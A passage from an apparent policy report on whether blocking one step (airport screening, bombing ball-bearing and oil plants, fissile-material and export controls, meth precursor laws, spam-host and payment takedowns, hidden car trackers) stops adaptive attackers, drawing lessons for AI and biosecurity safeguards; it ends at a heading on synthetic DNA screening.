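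Such models need information that defenders rarely have. Zhuang and Bier assume that each side knows what the other wants, and they intend their model to give qualitative insight because its inputs are often hard to estimate. Defender–attacker–defender models have the same weakness. In the port example, changing one assumption about the attacker's aims reversed the advice.

### How much substitution happens

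Airport screening provides some of the best evidence. Koerner reports in *The Year of the Skyjacker* that hijackers seized at least 130 commercial flights in the United States in the five years before the government began requiring physical screening of all passengers on 5 January 1973. Five months later, Time's *Eureka! Something Works* reported that nobody had hijacked a domestic airliner since.

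In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) estimated how six policies affected the whole mix of attacks, using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which the number of attacks of one kind can depend on earlier numbers of every kind. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges with hostages in the long run but increased assassinations.

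Enders and Sandler had expected terrorists to replace one kind of attack with another. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders says that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, so they switch to similar attacks when one kind requires more of them. But the data also showed some kinds of attack rising and falling together. Metal detectors reduced both hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, so guarding one target can sometimes help protect another.

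The US Justice Department summarises a review of five such studies in CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports*. On average, tighter airport security led to about six fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. This result is compatible with a modest fall or rise in total attacks, so it does not prove that substitution cancelled out the benefit. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so their results are not fully independent.

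Incident counts also don't measure severity. The US National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion that attackers who bypassed protected facilities and targeted people instead may have caused fewer incidents but harmed more people. Screening therefore looks very successful against hijacking but much less successful against terrorism in general. Similarly, an AI safeguard may make one weapon harder to build without reducing the risk of mass casualties by the same amount.

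Studies of ordinary crime are more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime. It found displacement, where crime shifted to another place, time, target or method, in 26% of 574 observations. It found diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell beyond the reach of the measure, in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, when crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved. Diffusion may occur because offenders don't know exactly where protection ends. For the same reason, hidden trackers in some cars can deter thieves from stealing others.

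These results are consistent with the findings on terrorism because many burglars act on an opportunity and may give up if it disappears, while an organised group with a political aim is more likely to look for another way to achieve it. Evaluations of local measures may also miss offenders who move far away or wait until the evaluation is over. Someone who drifts towards violence because an AI model makes it look easy may behave more like an opportunistic burglar than like a member of the IRA, but a well-funded weapons programme probably would not.

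### Limits to adaptation

Adapting takes time and resources, even when it works. The IRA regularly searched its buildings and vehicles for listening and tracking devices, and RAND describes such work as a "drag" on the group. Brendan Hughes, a senior member, said surveillance technology had brought the IRA almost to a standstill. Some responses also hurt the attacker politically. The IRA built larger bombs to overcome stronger buildings, but the extra damage harmed people whose support it wanted. The Tamil Tigers decided against larger bombs for that reason.

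Lack of knowledge also slows attackers down. At one stage the IRA's bombs stopped detonating as planned, and the group had no practical way to find out why. It eventually solved the problem by trial and error, which took considerable time and effort. Groups can pass on simple countermeasures as written instructions, but those that need special equipment or expertise are harder to copy. Interviewees told RAND that some dissident republican groups had reverted to simpler methods, even though some of their members had come from the IRA. An AI model that could work out why an attempt had failed would make lack of knowledge less of an obstacle.

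RAND concludes that defensive technology helps most before attackers work out a response, and that this period is shorter if they can borrow one from someone else. Its evidence may exaggerate how often attackers succeed, because RAND studied experienced groups in long conflicts. RAND also accepts that there were probably defences the groups never overcame and that remain secret.

Habit can make attackers more predictable. Jackson and colleagues studied past responses to defences, online postings and seized documents to identify which kinds of adaptation al-Qaeda and associated groups preferred. A group may also prepare for one setting and be less ready for another. The IRA trained its members to resist questioning for seven days, because British law allowed police to hold suspects for that long without charge. The same training would have been less useful in a country that allowed longer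 detention.

Fear of being caught can lead attackers to give up instead of switching to another approach. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) reports that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976 and that hijackings fell substantially. Courts had also begun imposing much longer sentences, averaging almost 30 years for those convicted from 1972 to 1974, so airport screening may not explain the whole fall. But *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) also found that new attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. Switching also risks exposure, because an attacker who contacts a new supplier or tries an unfamiliar method gives defenders another chance to notice.

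## Bottlenecks in war industry and nuclear weapons

The IRA and the other groups that RAND studied had to adapt on small budgets. A government can devote years and whole industries to getting around a blocked step, so it is a harder test of necessity and persistence. Two large cases are useful because planners identified the bottleneck in advance. In the Second World War, the Allies tried to cripple German arms production by bombing ball-bearing factories, and German industry was the adaptive adversary. Since 1945, governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling the material that every such weapon needs.

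### Why planners chose ball bearings

In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, ordered a study of how far bombing could wear down the German war effort and when that would permit an invasion of western Europe. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the study committee included two men from New York finance and a historian but no specialist in industrial engineering. It still asked sensible questions about each industry, covering Germany's minimum needs, total capacity, stocks and substitutes, and how long lost production would take to affect the front. Air force analysts had already learned that estimates of need could be too high. American railway experts had told them that any loss of capacity would be serious, but further study suggested that the United States could lose almost a third of its railway capacity without harming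 the war effort.

The committee advised the air force to destroy a large part of a few essential industries instead of a small part of many. It listed ball bearings second, after fighter aircraft. Bearings let the moving parts of a machine turn with little friction, and a typical aircraft engine used more than 1,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt*. Factories in the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt made about half of the Axis supply. American and British experts believed that Germany had not stockpiled bearings, that stockpiling them was impractical, and that only the larger plants could make the full range. The committee expected an attack to affect German forces within about a month.

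The planners were right that German industry needed bearings, but they had much less evidence that Germany had no other way to get them. In 1939 the British Air Ministry had warned that a country organised for war could often make an essential product in other factories or by other processes.

### The raids on Schweinfurt

About 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943, and 36 did not return. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a team that examined German factories and records at the end of the war, found that the town's bearing output in September was 35% of its earlier level. Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, so the country had lost roughly a third of its bearing production.

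Losses were far heavier in the second raid, on 14 October. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, 291 bombers set out, 228 reached the target and 60 were lost. The bombing was accurate, with 88 direct hits on factory buildings. Arnold told reporters, "Now we have got Schweinfurt." Allied interpreters estimated that the raid had destroyed more than half of Germany's capacity to make bearings, but it had damaged only about 10% of the machines, because bombs wrecked buildings much more easily than the machine tools inside them.

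The Eighth Air Force, which flew these missions from England, had lost 148 bombers in six days and had no fighters with the range to escort them. It did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. The German government used the pause to appoint an official with unlimited priority for workers and materials, who began dispersing the bearing industry. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on substantial stocks, which the Allied experts had thought it impracticable to keep. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its earlier level. The Survey found "no evidence" that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

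Germany could also buy bearings from Sweden and Switzerland, as Maxwell Air Force Base's *'Black Thursday'* notes. It is hard to tell how much this helped. Time reported during the war that Germany had come to depend heavily on the Swedish company SKF, but its report assumed that bombing might have put the Schweinfurt plants out of production. Bombers could not attack factories in neutral countries, so American officials tried to stop the imports with money and diplomacy. In May 1944 they sent a negotiator to Sweden with authority to spend $30 million, according to Grey River Argus' *Swedish Ball-Bearings* (1944).

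### Essential goods and essential uses

The American economist Mancur Olson set out in 1962 to explain why attacks on "essential" industries so often disappointed their planners. An essay on the economics site VoxEU summarises his answer as substitution. German manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many places where simpler plain bearings would do. When supplies fell, they could save the remaining ball bearings for the uses that needed them, while the government moved workers and equipment from less important industries to rebuild the lost capacity.

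Olson criticised planning models that assumed each product needed its inputs in fixed proportions (an elasticity of substitution of zero), so that losing half the bearings meant losing half the tanks. A country can depend on a good without needing most of its current supply. Suppose it makes 100,000 bearings a month and has only 40,000 uses for which nothing else will do. Bombers can destroy 60% of its capacity without affecting those uses. If they destroy 70%, the country is short of 10,000 bearings a month, and a stock of 60,000 will cover the gap for six months, perhaps long enough to rebuild. If they destroy 90%, the same stock lasts two months.

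Britain's food supply is another of Olson's examples. Before the war, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942, German submarines and other pressures on shipping had halved food imports from their level in the first nine months of the war, but calories per person stayed about the same. According to Harrison and Voth's *War of attrition* (2024), farmers ploughed up grassland to grow crops, and people ate more grain and potatoes and less sugar, fruit and fish. Although people need food to live, a rich country can give up many of its uses for food.

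Olson expected substitution to fail when a country was too poor to have many inessential uses of a good, or when an enemy cut off nearly all of the supply. Schweinfurt is also a weaker test of his theory than it seems, because the October raid left about nine in ten machines undamaged. Repair may explain as much of the recovery as substitution does.

### Would more raids have worked?

Albert Speer, the minister in charge of German arms production, thought the Allies had chosen a good target but failed to follow up. He recalled warning Hitler in September 1942 that Schweinfurt was crucial, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids*. In a July 1945 statement to the Allies, reproduced on the military history site EUCMH (2022), he said that destroying the bearing industry would have stopped arms production completely within four months, and in some important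 areas within two to eight weeks. The attacks would have had to come quickly enough to prevent rebuilding.

Speer may have overstated how close German industry came to disaster. Harrison and Voth point out that German officials had reasons to exaggerate their achievements or blame others, and Speer's success in raising production looks more impressive if disaster was close. But the Survey's specialists also thought that the supply of bearings might have become critical if the Allies had followed up the two raids of 1943. This is consistent with their finding that the actual raids had no measurable effect.

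The Allies could not have kept up such attacks in 1943. They lost about a fifth of the bombers they sent on 14 October, and at that rate a force without replacements would shrink to about a quarter of its size after six raids. By the time the bombers returned in February 1944, the Germans had reorganised the bearing industry so thoroughly that, according to the official history, further attempts to destroy it were hopeless. If Speer was right, bearings were a chokepoint for a few months, but the Allies lacked the means to control it during that time.

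### Oil in 1944

The campaign against oil began on 12 May 1944. Germany had little natural oil and relied heavily on 13 large plants that made synthetic fuel, which were almost its only source of aviation fuel. The Survey gives these figures for output in tons per month:

| Output of synthetic plants | Before the attacks | Summer 1944 | September 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 316,000 | 107,000 (June) | 17,000 |
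| Aviation fuel | 175,000 (April) | 30,000 (July) | 5,000 |

The Germans tried to repeat what had worked for bearings. They appointed another official with overriding priority, who used as many as 350,000 people to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants. These workers could often restart a plant within days. Leuna, the largest, was partly working again about ten days after the first raid. But the Allies now had long-range fighters to protect their bombers, and the bombers kept returning. They attacked Leuna 22 times, and its production from the first raid to the end of the war averaged 9% of capacity.

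Germany was less able to find a substitute for synthetic fuel, which was already a substitute for the natural oil it lacked. Soviet forces cut off the main foreign source, Romania, in August 1944. The plants were huge and complex, so the Germans could not easily split them into small workshops. Fuel had been scarce throughout the war, and the armed forces used up their stocks within about six months of the first attacks. Commanders then had to cut pilot training. In December the German army launched its offensive in the Ardennes without enough fuel to complete it, hoping to capture Allied supplies.

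A side effect of the same attacks illustrates the limit Olson described. Synthetic oil plants also supplied much of the nitrogen that Germany needed for fertiliser and explosives. As nitrogen production fell from about 75,000 tons a month to about 20,000, the government protected ammunition production by taking nitrogen from farmers. This worked until there was almost none left to take. Explosives production then fell, and factories began padding shell fillings with rock salt.

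American planners had not foreseen how well an attack on oil would work. Arnold's committee had ranked oil below bearings, apparently because it thought Germany had enough spare refining capacity to soften the blow. The committee had asked the right questions about both industries, but it overestimated Germany's ability to adapt in oil and underestimated it in bearings. Experts disagreed about electricity even after the war. The Survey concluded that power stations would have been an excellent target, while Speer said the Allies would have had to hit a comparatively large number of them.

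The two campaigns are hard to compare fairly because the Allies were also much stronger by 1944. They dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of that year, compared with 150,700 in all of 1943. The Survey accepts that a target that survived an attack in 1943 might not have survived one a year later. Bearings might look more like a chokepoint if the Allies had attacked them with the force they used against oil.

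Oil may not have been the decisive target either. Harrison and Voth favour the view that attacks on transport caused the final collapse of arms production. A British survey team compared 31 railway districts during 1944 and found that shipments fell sharply in the 23 that the Allies had bombed but not in the others. Arms production fell one or two months later. The team's leader had argued for bombing railways during the war, so he was not neutral, but the comparison between districts is better evidence than his opinion.

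Every factory needed transport, but no single railway junction was essential. Like the "bottleneck" that Harris and Ross found in the Soviet rail system, German transport consisted of many links, and the Allies needed a very large force to block enough of them. German adaptation had also made the railways a more valuable target, because factories that had dispersed to escape bombing depended more on them to bring their parts together. Similarly, an attacker who finds a way round one defence may come to rely more heavily on another step.

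### Fissile material and non-state groups

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nobody has found an ordinary industrial product that can replace it. Natural uranium contains too little of the right isotope, so a weapon-maker must either enrich it, which means increasing that isotope's share, or produce plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel. Only governments, or companies under their supervision, have built the plants to do this. Guards can lock up the finished material, and inspectors can count it.

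Fissile material is the best historical example of a chokepoint that has held against terrorist groups. No non-state group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in the 1990s, and Aum Shinrikyo, which had much more money and technical talent than most such groups, looked into nuclear weapons. Neither could realistically make fissile material, so their best hope was to steal or buy it from a country that had.

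This record cannot establish how much controlling the material has helped, because few groups have made a serious attempt, and a group that acquired the material would still have to design and build a weapon without being caught. The controls have also failed at times. In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, European police seized small amounts of smuggled weapon-usable material. Even perfect controls would protect only against nuclear weapons, and Aum went on to kill people with nerve agent.

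### How states got round supplier controls

States need fissile material too, but they can produce their own. Exporting countries have therefore tried to control the specialised equipment and materials used in enrichment and plutonium production. These goods are less of a chokepoint than fissile material itself, because some weapon-makers can avoid buying them.

Pakistan's programme began with knowledge taken from a European one. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that British, Dutch and German partners founded Urenco in 1971 to market enrichment by gas centrifuge, a machine that separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the project. He returned home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about suppliers, and became head of Pakistan's enrichment effort.

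Khan later helped run a network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It used trading companies in Dubai and had a factory in Malaysia make centrifuge parts, so its customers could get equipment without buying directly from established suppliers. But intelligence agencies also had more people and shipments to follow. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya announced two months later that it would give up its weapons programmes, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

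After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly pursued uranium enrichment, including by electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned for cheaper methods. Export controls and intelligence agencies had neglected this method and focused on those that modern programmes were expected to choose. International inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared but discovered the extent of the secret programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1992, the main exporting countries agreed to control many more goods with both civilian and nuclear uses.

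A method that looks uneconomic to a company may still suit a government that wants secrecy more than profit. Methods can also become attractive again as technology improves. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, describes how few people noticed when General Electric acquired the rights to a laser enrichment process in 2006. An American enrichment company had abandoned its own laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. Controls might therefore overlook such a method, though developing an alternative can be difficult.

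### Kemp's argument and the value of delay

Khan's customers needed a foreign supplier, but *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that many states no longer do. Better information, design methods and manufacturing tools have made old technology easier to reproduce. Kemp concludes, partly from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, that nearly all states could now make a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. According to MIT News' account of his study, existing policies would not have stopped past programmes.

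If Kemp is right, the premise of persistence no longer holds for export controls, because refusing to sell equipment stops fewer states as more of them learn to make their own. Kemp adds that secret centrifuge programmes are extremely hard to detect, and suggests that policy may have to return to why states want nuclear weapons. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that American specialists have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict technology or influence those motives, and doubts that one article will settle the matter.

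Supporters of export controls can reply that delay is valuable even if a determined state would eventually succeed. Suppose controls add five years to a weapons programme, and there is a 10% chance each year that the government falls, changes its mind or accepts a diplomatic deal. The chance that the programme ends during those five years is then 41%. If the yearly chance is only 1%, it is 5%. The value of the delay therefore depends on what other governments do during that time.

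The cases of Iraq and Libya partly support this reply. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon in 1991, ten years after the attack on Osirak, when war and inspections ended its programme. Libya had spent years buying equipment but was far from a weapon when it gave up. Neither case shows how much of the delay came from export controls, since both countries also had technical and organisational problems. If Kemp is right, the delay will probably also shrink as manufacturing improves. Controls may still be worth having, but governments cannot assume that a programme will take as long as the last one did.

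### What separates the cases

The differences between these cases come down to five things:

| | Ball bearings, 1943 | Oil, 1944 | Fissile material, non-state groups | Enrichment equipment, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other bearings and imports | Few | None | Other suppliers and methods, or their own production |
| Stocks | Substantial | Used up in about six months | None of their own | Matter less if a state can make its own equipment |
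| Time | Four months without a raid on Schweinfurt | Repeated attacks interrupted repairs | No realistic way to make the material by waiting | Years to develop a programme |
| Visibility to defenders | Buildings visible, but machine damage and stocks hard to judge | Large plants that were hard to move | Material that guards and inspectors can track | Secret plants may escape notice |
| Attacker's resources | A large economy with spare capacity | A large economy under growing strain | Small | A national budget |

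In the columns on war industry, the "attacker" is Germany, as the side trying to get round the block.

The effect of a block depends on how long it lasts compared with the adversary's stocks. A three-month block achieves little against an adversary with six months of supplies, while a year-long one may be decisive. Defenders may not be able to see enough to make this comparison. The Allies could photograph factories but could not see how many bearings manufacturers had in stock or were using unnecessarily. Inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem, because they could learn little from the sites they were allowed to visit about those they did not know existed.

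An attacker's resources affect nearly everything else in the table, so defenders who call a step a chokepoint need to say which attackers they mean. Controls on fissile material can stop a terrorist group even if controls on enrichment equipment only delay a government.

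## Bottlenecks in illegal markets

Historians still disagree about what would have happened in Germany or Iraq without a particular raid or export control. The effect of blocking a step in an illegal market is easier to measure, because researchers can compare monthly drug prices, spam volumes or car thefts before and after the block. The adversary is also different, because a market contains many sellers who want to make money. Some will give up if a block makes the business unprofitable, but new ones may replace them.

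### An ingredient of methamphetamine

Methamphetamine looks like a good candidate for a chokepoint. It is synthetic, and its critical ingredients come from a complex, large-scale industrial process, as Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013). Production of these ingredients is therefore concentrated, and governments have few suppliers to watch.

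In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of these ingredients. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used California data to compare the market before and after the disruption, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*.

| Measure | Change after the government acted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
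| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

After four months, officials who watched only the price would have thought the effect was over, but the drug was probably still weaker than before and fewer people were going to hospital. Even a temporary effect can be worth having. If admissions halved at once and then rose steadily back to normal over 18 months, the action prevented as many admissions as California would normally have had in four and a half months. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

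Dobkin and colleagues criticize the earlier study, which two of them wrote, because comparing one market over time can be misleading if something else changed in the same months. They add that the 1995 disruption was probably one of the two largest and most abrupt in any developed country in 40 years, so ordinary enforcement is likely to achieve less.

Dobkin and colleagues' own study covers a more ordinary measure, state restrictions on shops' sales of cold medicines that contained a methamphetamine ingredient. Congress had tightened the rules on ingredients several times since 1988, and each time producers switched to sources that the rules did not yet cover. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of the medicines. They typically limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the medicines out of customers' reach, and most also required identification. Because the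 states acted on different dates, Dobkin and colleagues could compare those that already had a law with those that did not.

The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by an estimated 36%. The drop was largest among small laboratories, so production in the United States fell by less, about 25%. But there was no evidence that the purity-adjusted price rose, and no significant change in how often workers and hospital patients tested positive for the drug. People could apparently get methamphetamine from elsewhere, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had evidence that imports from Mexico rose at about that time.

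A comparison between states would not show the effect if one state's law raised prices in every state. Even so, it is most likely that local laboratories needed the ingredient but local users did not depend on it. Foreign producers needed ingredients too, but rules for American shops could not reach their suppliers. The laws still did some good, because the laboratories are dangerous and leave toxic waste, but they also inconvenienced everyone who bought cold medicine.

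Changes also followed ingredient controls in the Czech Republic. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, looked for abrupt shifts in figures for methamphetamine-related arrests and non-fatal poisonings, and found them in most of the series at around the time the government tightened its rules. The timing suggests the rules may have had an effect, but other causes are possible.

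Controls have not kept methamphetamine scarce in the United States. *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time* cites DEA data showing that methamphetamine seizures in Pennsylvania rose by 1,500% between 2008 and 2023. Seizures depend partly on how hard police look, but trafficking of methamphetamine and cocaine also lowered prices and raised potency in the region, as one would expect if supply were plentiful.

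### The closure of McColo

On 11 November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation into its customers. McColo had housed the servers that controlled six major botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75% of the world's daily spam to those botnets.

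Spam fell immediately after McColo was shut down, but estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw a fall of about 60% and suggests that the lower figures came from places that counted messages only after blocklists had removed many of them. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) confirmed the drop at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, but also found that existing defences became less useful. Spam caught by a blacklist of known senders fell by more than spam as a whole, so the closure had mostly removed messages that were relatively easy to catch. The benefit to email users was therefore probably smaller than the headline figures imply.

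Spam began to rise again after two weeks and was back to its old level in four months. McColo's closure had cut the spammers off from the infected computers but left the computers infected, so the spammers needed only a new place for their control servers. When McColo briefly got back online through another network, Spamhaus saw the computers start sending spam again within hours.

Later closures had even less effect. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), spam recovered in less than a month after the host 3FN went offline, and in two days after the host Real Host did. These hosts may have been less important than McColo, so the three recovery times are not strictly comparable. But spammers also seem to have prepared for the next closure. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggested that they were building sturdier botnets that each sent less spam, perhaps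 because they were wary of exposing a new host.

Security firms and governments then crippled or shut down several large botnets in late 2009 and early 2010, including one that had infected more than 250,000 computers. Google reported that spam in the first quarter of 2010 was 12% lower than in the previous quarter but 6% higher than a year earlier. Google was selling a spam filter and had an interest in saying that takedowns were not enough, but its figures do show a quick recovery.

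### Where the money went

Spammers also need to be paid. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced the spam business from the email to the delivery of the goods. They collected almost a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, covering medicines, counterfeit software and imitation luxury goods. They placed more than 100 orders and worked with the company that issued their payment cards to identify the banks receiving the money.

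Most spammers were advertisers working on commission for separate companies, which ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. These companies used many hosts and suppliers, but three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

Concentration alone did not make the banks a good place to intervene, because other parts of the business were concentrated too:

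| Resource | Share of the largest supplier | Alternatives | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 a name |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | Thousands of hosts and millions of hacked computers | On demand, at low cost |
| Seller's bank | More than 60% | Few banks willing to take the business | Days or weeks, and a possible loss of revenue |

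Many sellers may use the same supplier because it is cheap and does not ask questions. If it closes, they switch to another. A defender who counts only the suppliers in use today can therefore mistake a popular supplier for a necessary one.

### Why a new bank is harder to find than a new server

When someone pays by card, the money passes from the customer's bank through a card network, such as Visa, to the seller's bank. The seller's bank is liable if customers demand refunds or the card network imposes a fine, so many banks refuse risky businesses. Banks that do accept them commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days. A shop taking $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held back, and could lose all of it after a complaint.

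A new account also takes time to arrange. Levchenko and colleagues found no intermediary that would provide one in less than five days, and going directly to a bank could take weeks. They kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many sellers changed banks during that time, but only one bank outside the original group appeared.

The delay matters because defenders can get the replacement shut down too. Suppose it takes them 30 days each time, whether the target is a server or a bank account. A seller who can replace a server in one day is in business for 30 of every 31 days, or 97% of the time. A seller who needs three weeks to replace a bank account is in business for 30 of every 51 days, or 59% of the time. If defenders cut their own time to 10 days, these figures fall to 91% for the server and 32% for the bank account.

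Sellers can limit the damage from an account closure by keeping spare accounts. One online pharmacy used four banks at once, which cost more but meant that no single closure could stop it from taking payments.

The scarcity arose partly because most people in Western countries expected to pay online by card, and only Visa and Mastercard had enough of them as cardholders. A shop could use an obscure server without its customers noticing, but it could not easily get them to pay in an unfamiliar way.

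### Complaints to the card networks

Brand owners soon acted on this idea by buying goods from the shops, identifying the account that took the payment, and complaining to the card network, which could fine the seller's bank. Visa also tightened its rules in 2011. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 groups of online pharmacies and 15 of counterfeit software shops over two years, making 429 successful purchases. After a complaint, an account nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The test purchase cost the brand owner perhaps a few tens of dollars.

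The researchers also checked what happened when they next tried to buy from a seller whose account had gone out of use:

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

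Complaints mainly forced pharmacies to move to another bank, which could mean leaving more than $1 million behind, but did not make them more likely to stop taking cards. The software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint. This is weak evidence on its own because it comes from only 16 accounts, but the sellers' messages support it. One group told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum user soon reported that all the others had closed.

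McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because one large manufacturer pursued every seller and then each new account. A bank that took on such a customer could expect trouble within weeks. The pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and brand owners complained about them less systematically. The pharmacies still suffered, and one of their advertisers wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

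The sellers adapted. Two software shops kept their banks by dropping the products of the manufacturer that had complained, since only a brand's owner had the right to complain about that brand. Many pharmacies disguised what their payments were for. Others began asking new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, and one advertiser said that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Some software sellers tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* reports that payment firms serving these shops later built systems to filter out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

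McCoy and colleagues measured whether sellers could take payments, while the studies of McColo measured how much spam arrived. The payment campaign may therefore have hurt these businesses without reducing spam by a similar amount. Some refusals may also have occurred because sellers recognised the researchers. There is strong evidence that bank accounts were hard to replace, but weaker evidence about how much spam their loss prevented.

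### Hidden trackers in cars

Sellers of counterfeit software could see which accounts had closed, but car thieves could not tell from the outside which cars had LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps the police find a car after a theft. Installing LoJack therefore does not make that particular car less likely to be stolen.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how car theft changed as Lojack became available in different places. It went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and in South Florida in 1988, and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. Only a small proportion of owners bought it, yet NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that after Lojack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

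Other causes may have contributed to these falls. For example, if the company launched first where theft was unusually high, some of the decline might have happened anyway. But other crime in the same places changed little, which counts against a general fall in crime as the explanation and suggests that car thieves did not simply turn to burglary. They did not just move to the suburbs either, since theft also fell outside the central cities, though by less.

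The working-paper version of *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* contrasts LoJack, a hidden car tracker, with visible precautions such as deadbolts and barbed wire. A burglar who sees a deadbolt can try the house next door, so the deadbolt may protect its owner by shifting the burglary to a neighbour. A thief cannot tell which cars have LoJack and so cannot avoid them, which gives every owner in the area some protection.

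Even a small share of protected cars can worry a professional thief. If 2% of cars have a tracker, someone who steals a single car has a 2% chance of taking a tracked one, but someone who steals 50 a year has a 64% chance of taking at least one. The protection depends on thieves not knowing which cars have trackers. If a manufacturer announced that it had fitted them to every car of one model, thieves could choose a different model, and owners of other models might be worse off.

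### Replacement, concealment and exposure

The longest-lasting blocks in these markets were those that defenders could repeat faster than sellers could recover. Methamphetamine prices and spam volumes both returned to normal about four months after a single large disruption. The software manufacturer kept repeating its disruptions, as the Allied bombers did against oil plants in 1944, and each lost account hurt sellers because a new one was slow to obtain. The same persistence against web hosts would have achieved much less. Before relying on a chokepoint, defenders should therefore find out how quickly an attacker could replace what they remove, and whether they could remove the replacement faster.

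Concealment can make up for incomplete coverage. Everyone could see that McColo was gone, and methamphetamine producers could read the laws and look for gaps. Investigators' test purchases were more like LoJack, because a shop could not be sure which customers would complain. Shops that tried to find out lost sales to honest customers. But this kind of secrecy becomes less effective as attackers share information, as the shops did through their shared blacklists.

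The consequences of a failed attempt varied just as much. If a shop refuses to sell a customer cold medicine, the customer loses little and can try another shop, unless the first shop's records lead to an investigation. A spammer whose host closes loses a server. A seller whose bank closes an account may forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars and need weeks to find another bank, while a car thief who picks the wrong car may lead the police to him. Attackers who lose little by failing can keep testing a defence until they find a gap, but even a defence with gaps can discourage them from trying if failure exposes them.

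These sellers and thieves needed to succeed repeatedly because they were earning a living. Someone planning a single catastrophic attack does not need customers or a profit, so higher costs may not stop them. They would also risk detection only once, like someone who steals a single car, while a professional thief risks it with every theft. If a hidden safeguard covered 2% of the possible routes, they would have a 98% chance of missing it, so defenders need much fuller coverage against rare attackers with one goal than LoJack ever had.

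## Synthetic DNA as the step to guard

In June 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) published a strategy for screening synthetic DNA. It is the fullest current case for guarding one step against a rare, determined attacker. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, wrote the strategy.

### Why the authors chose DNA

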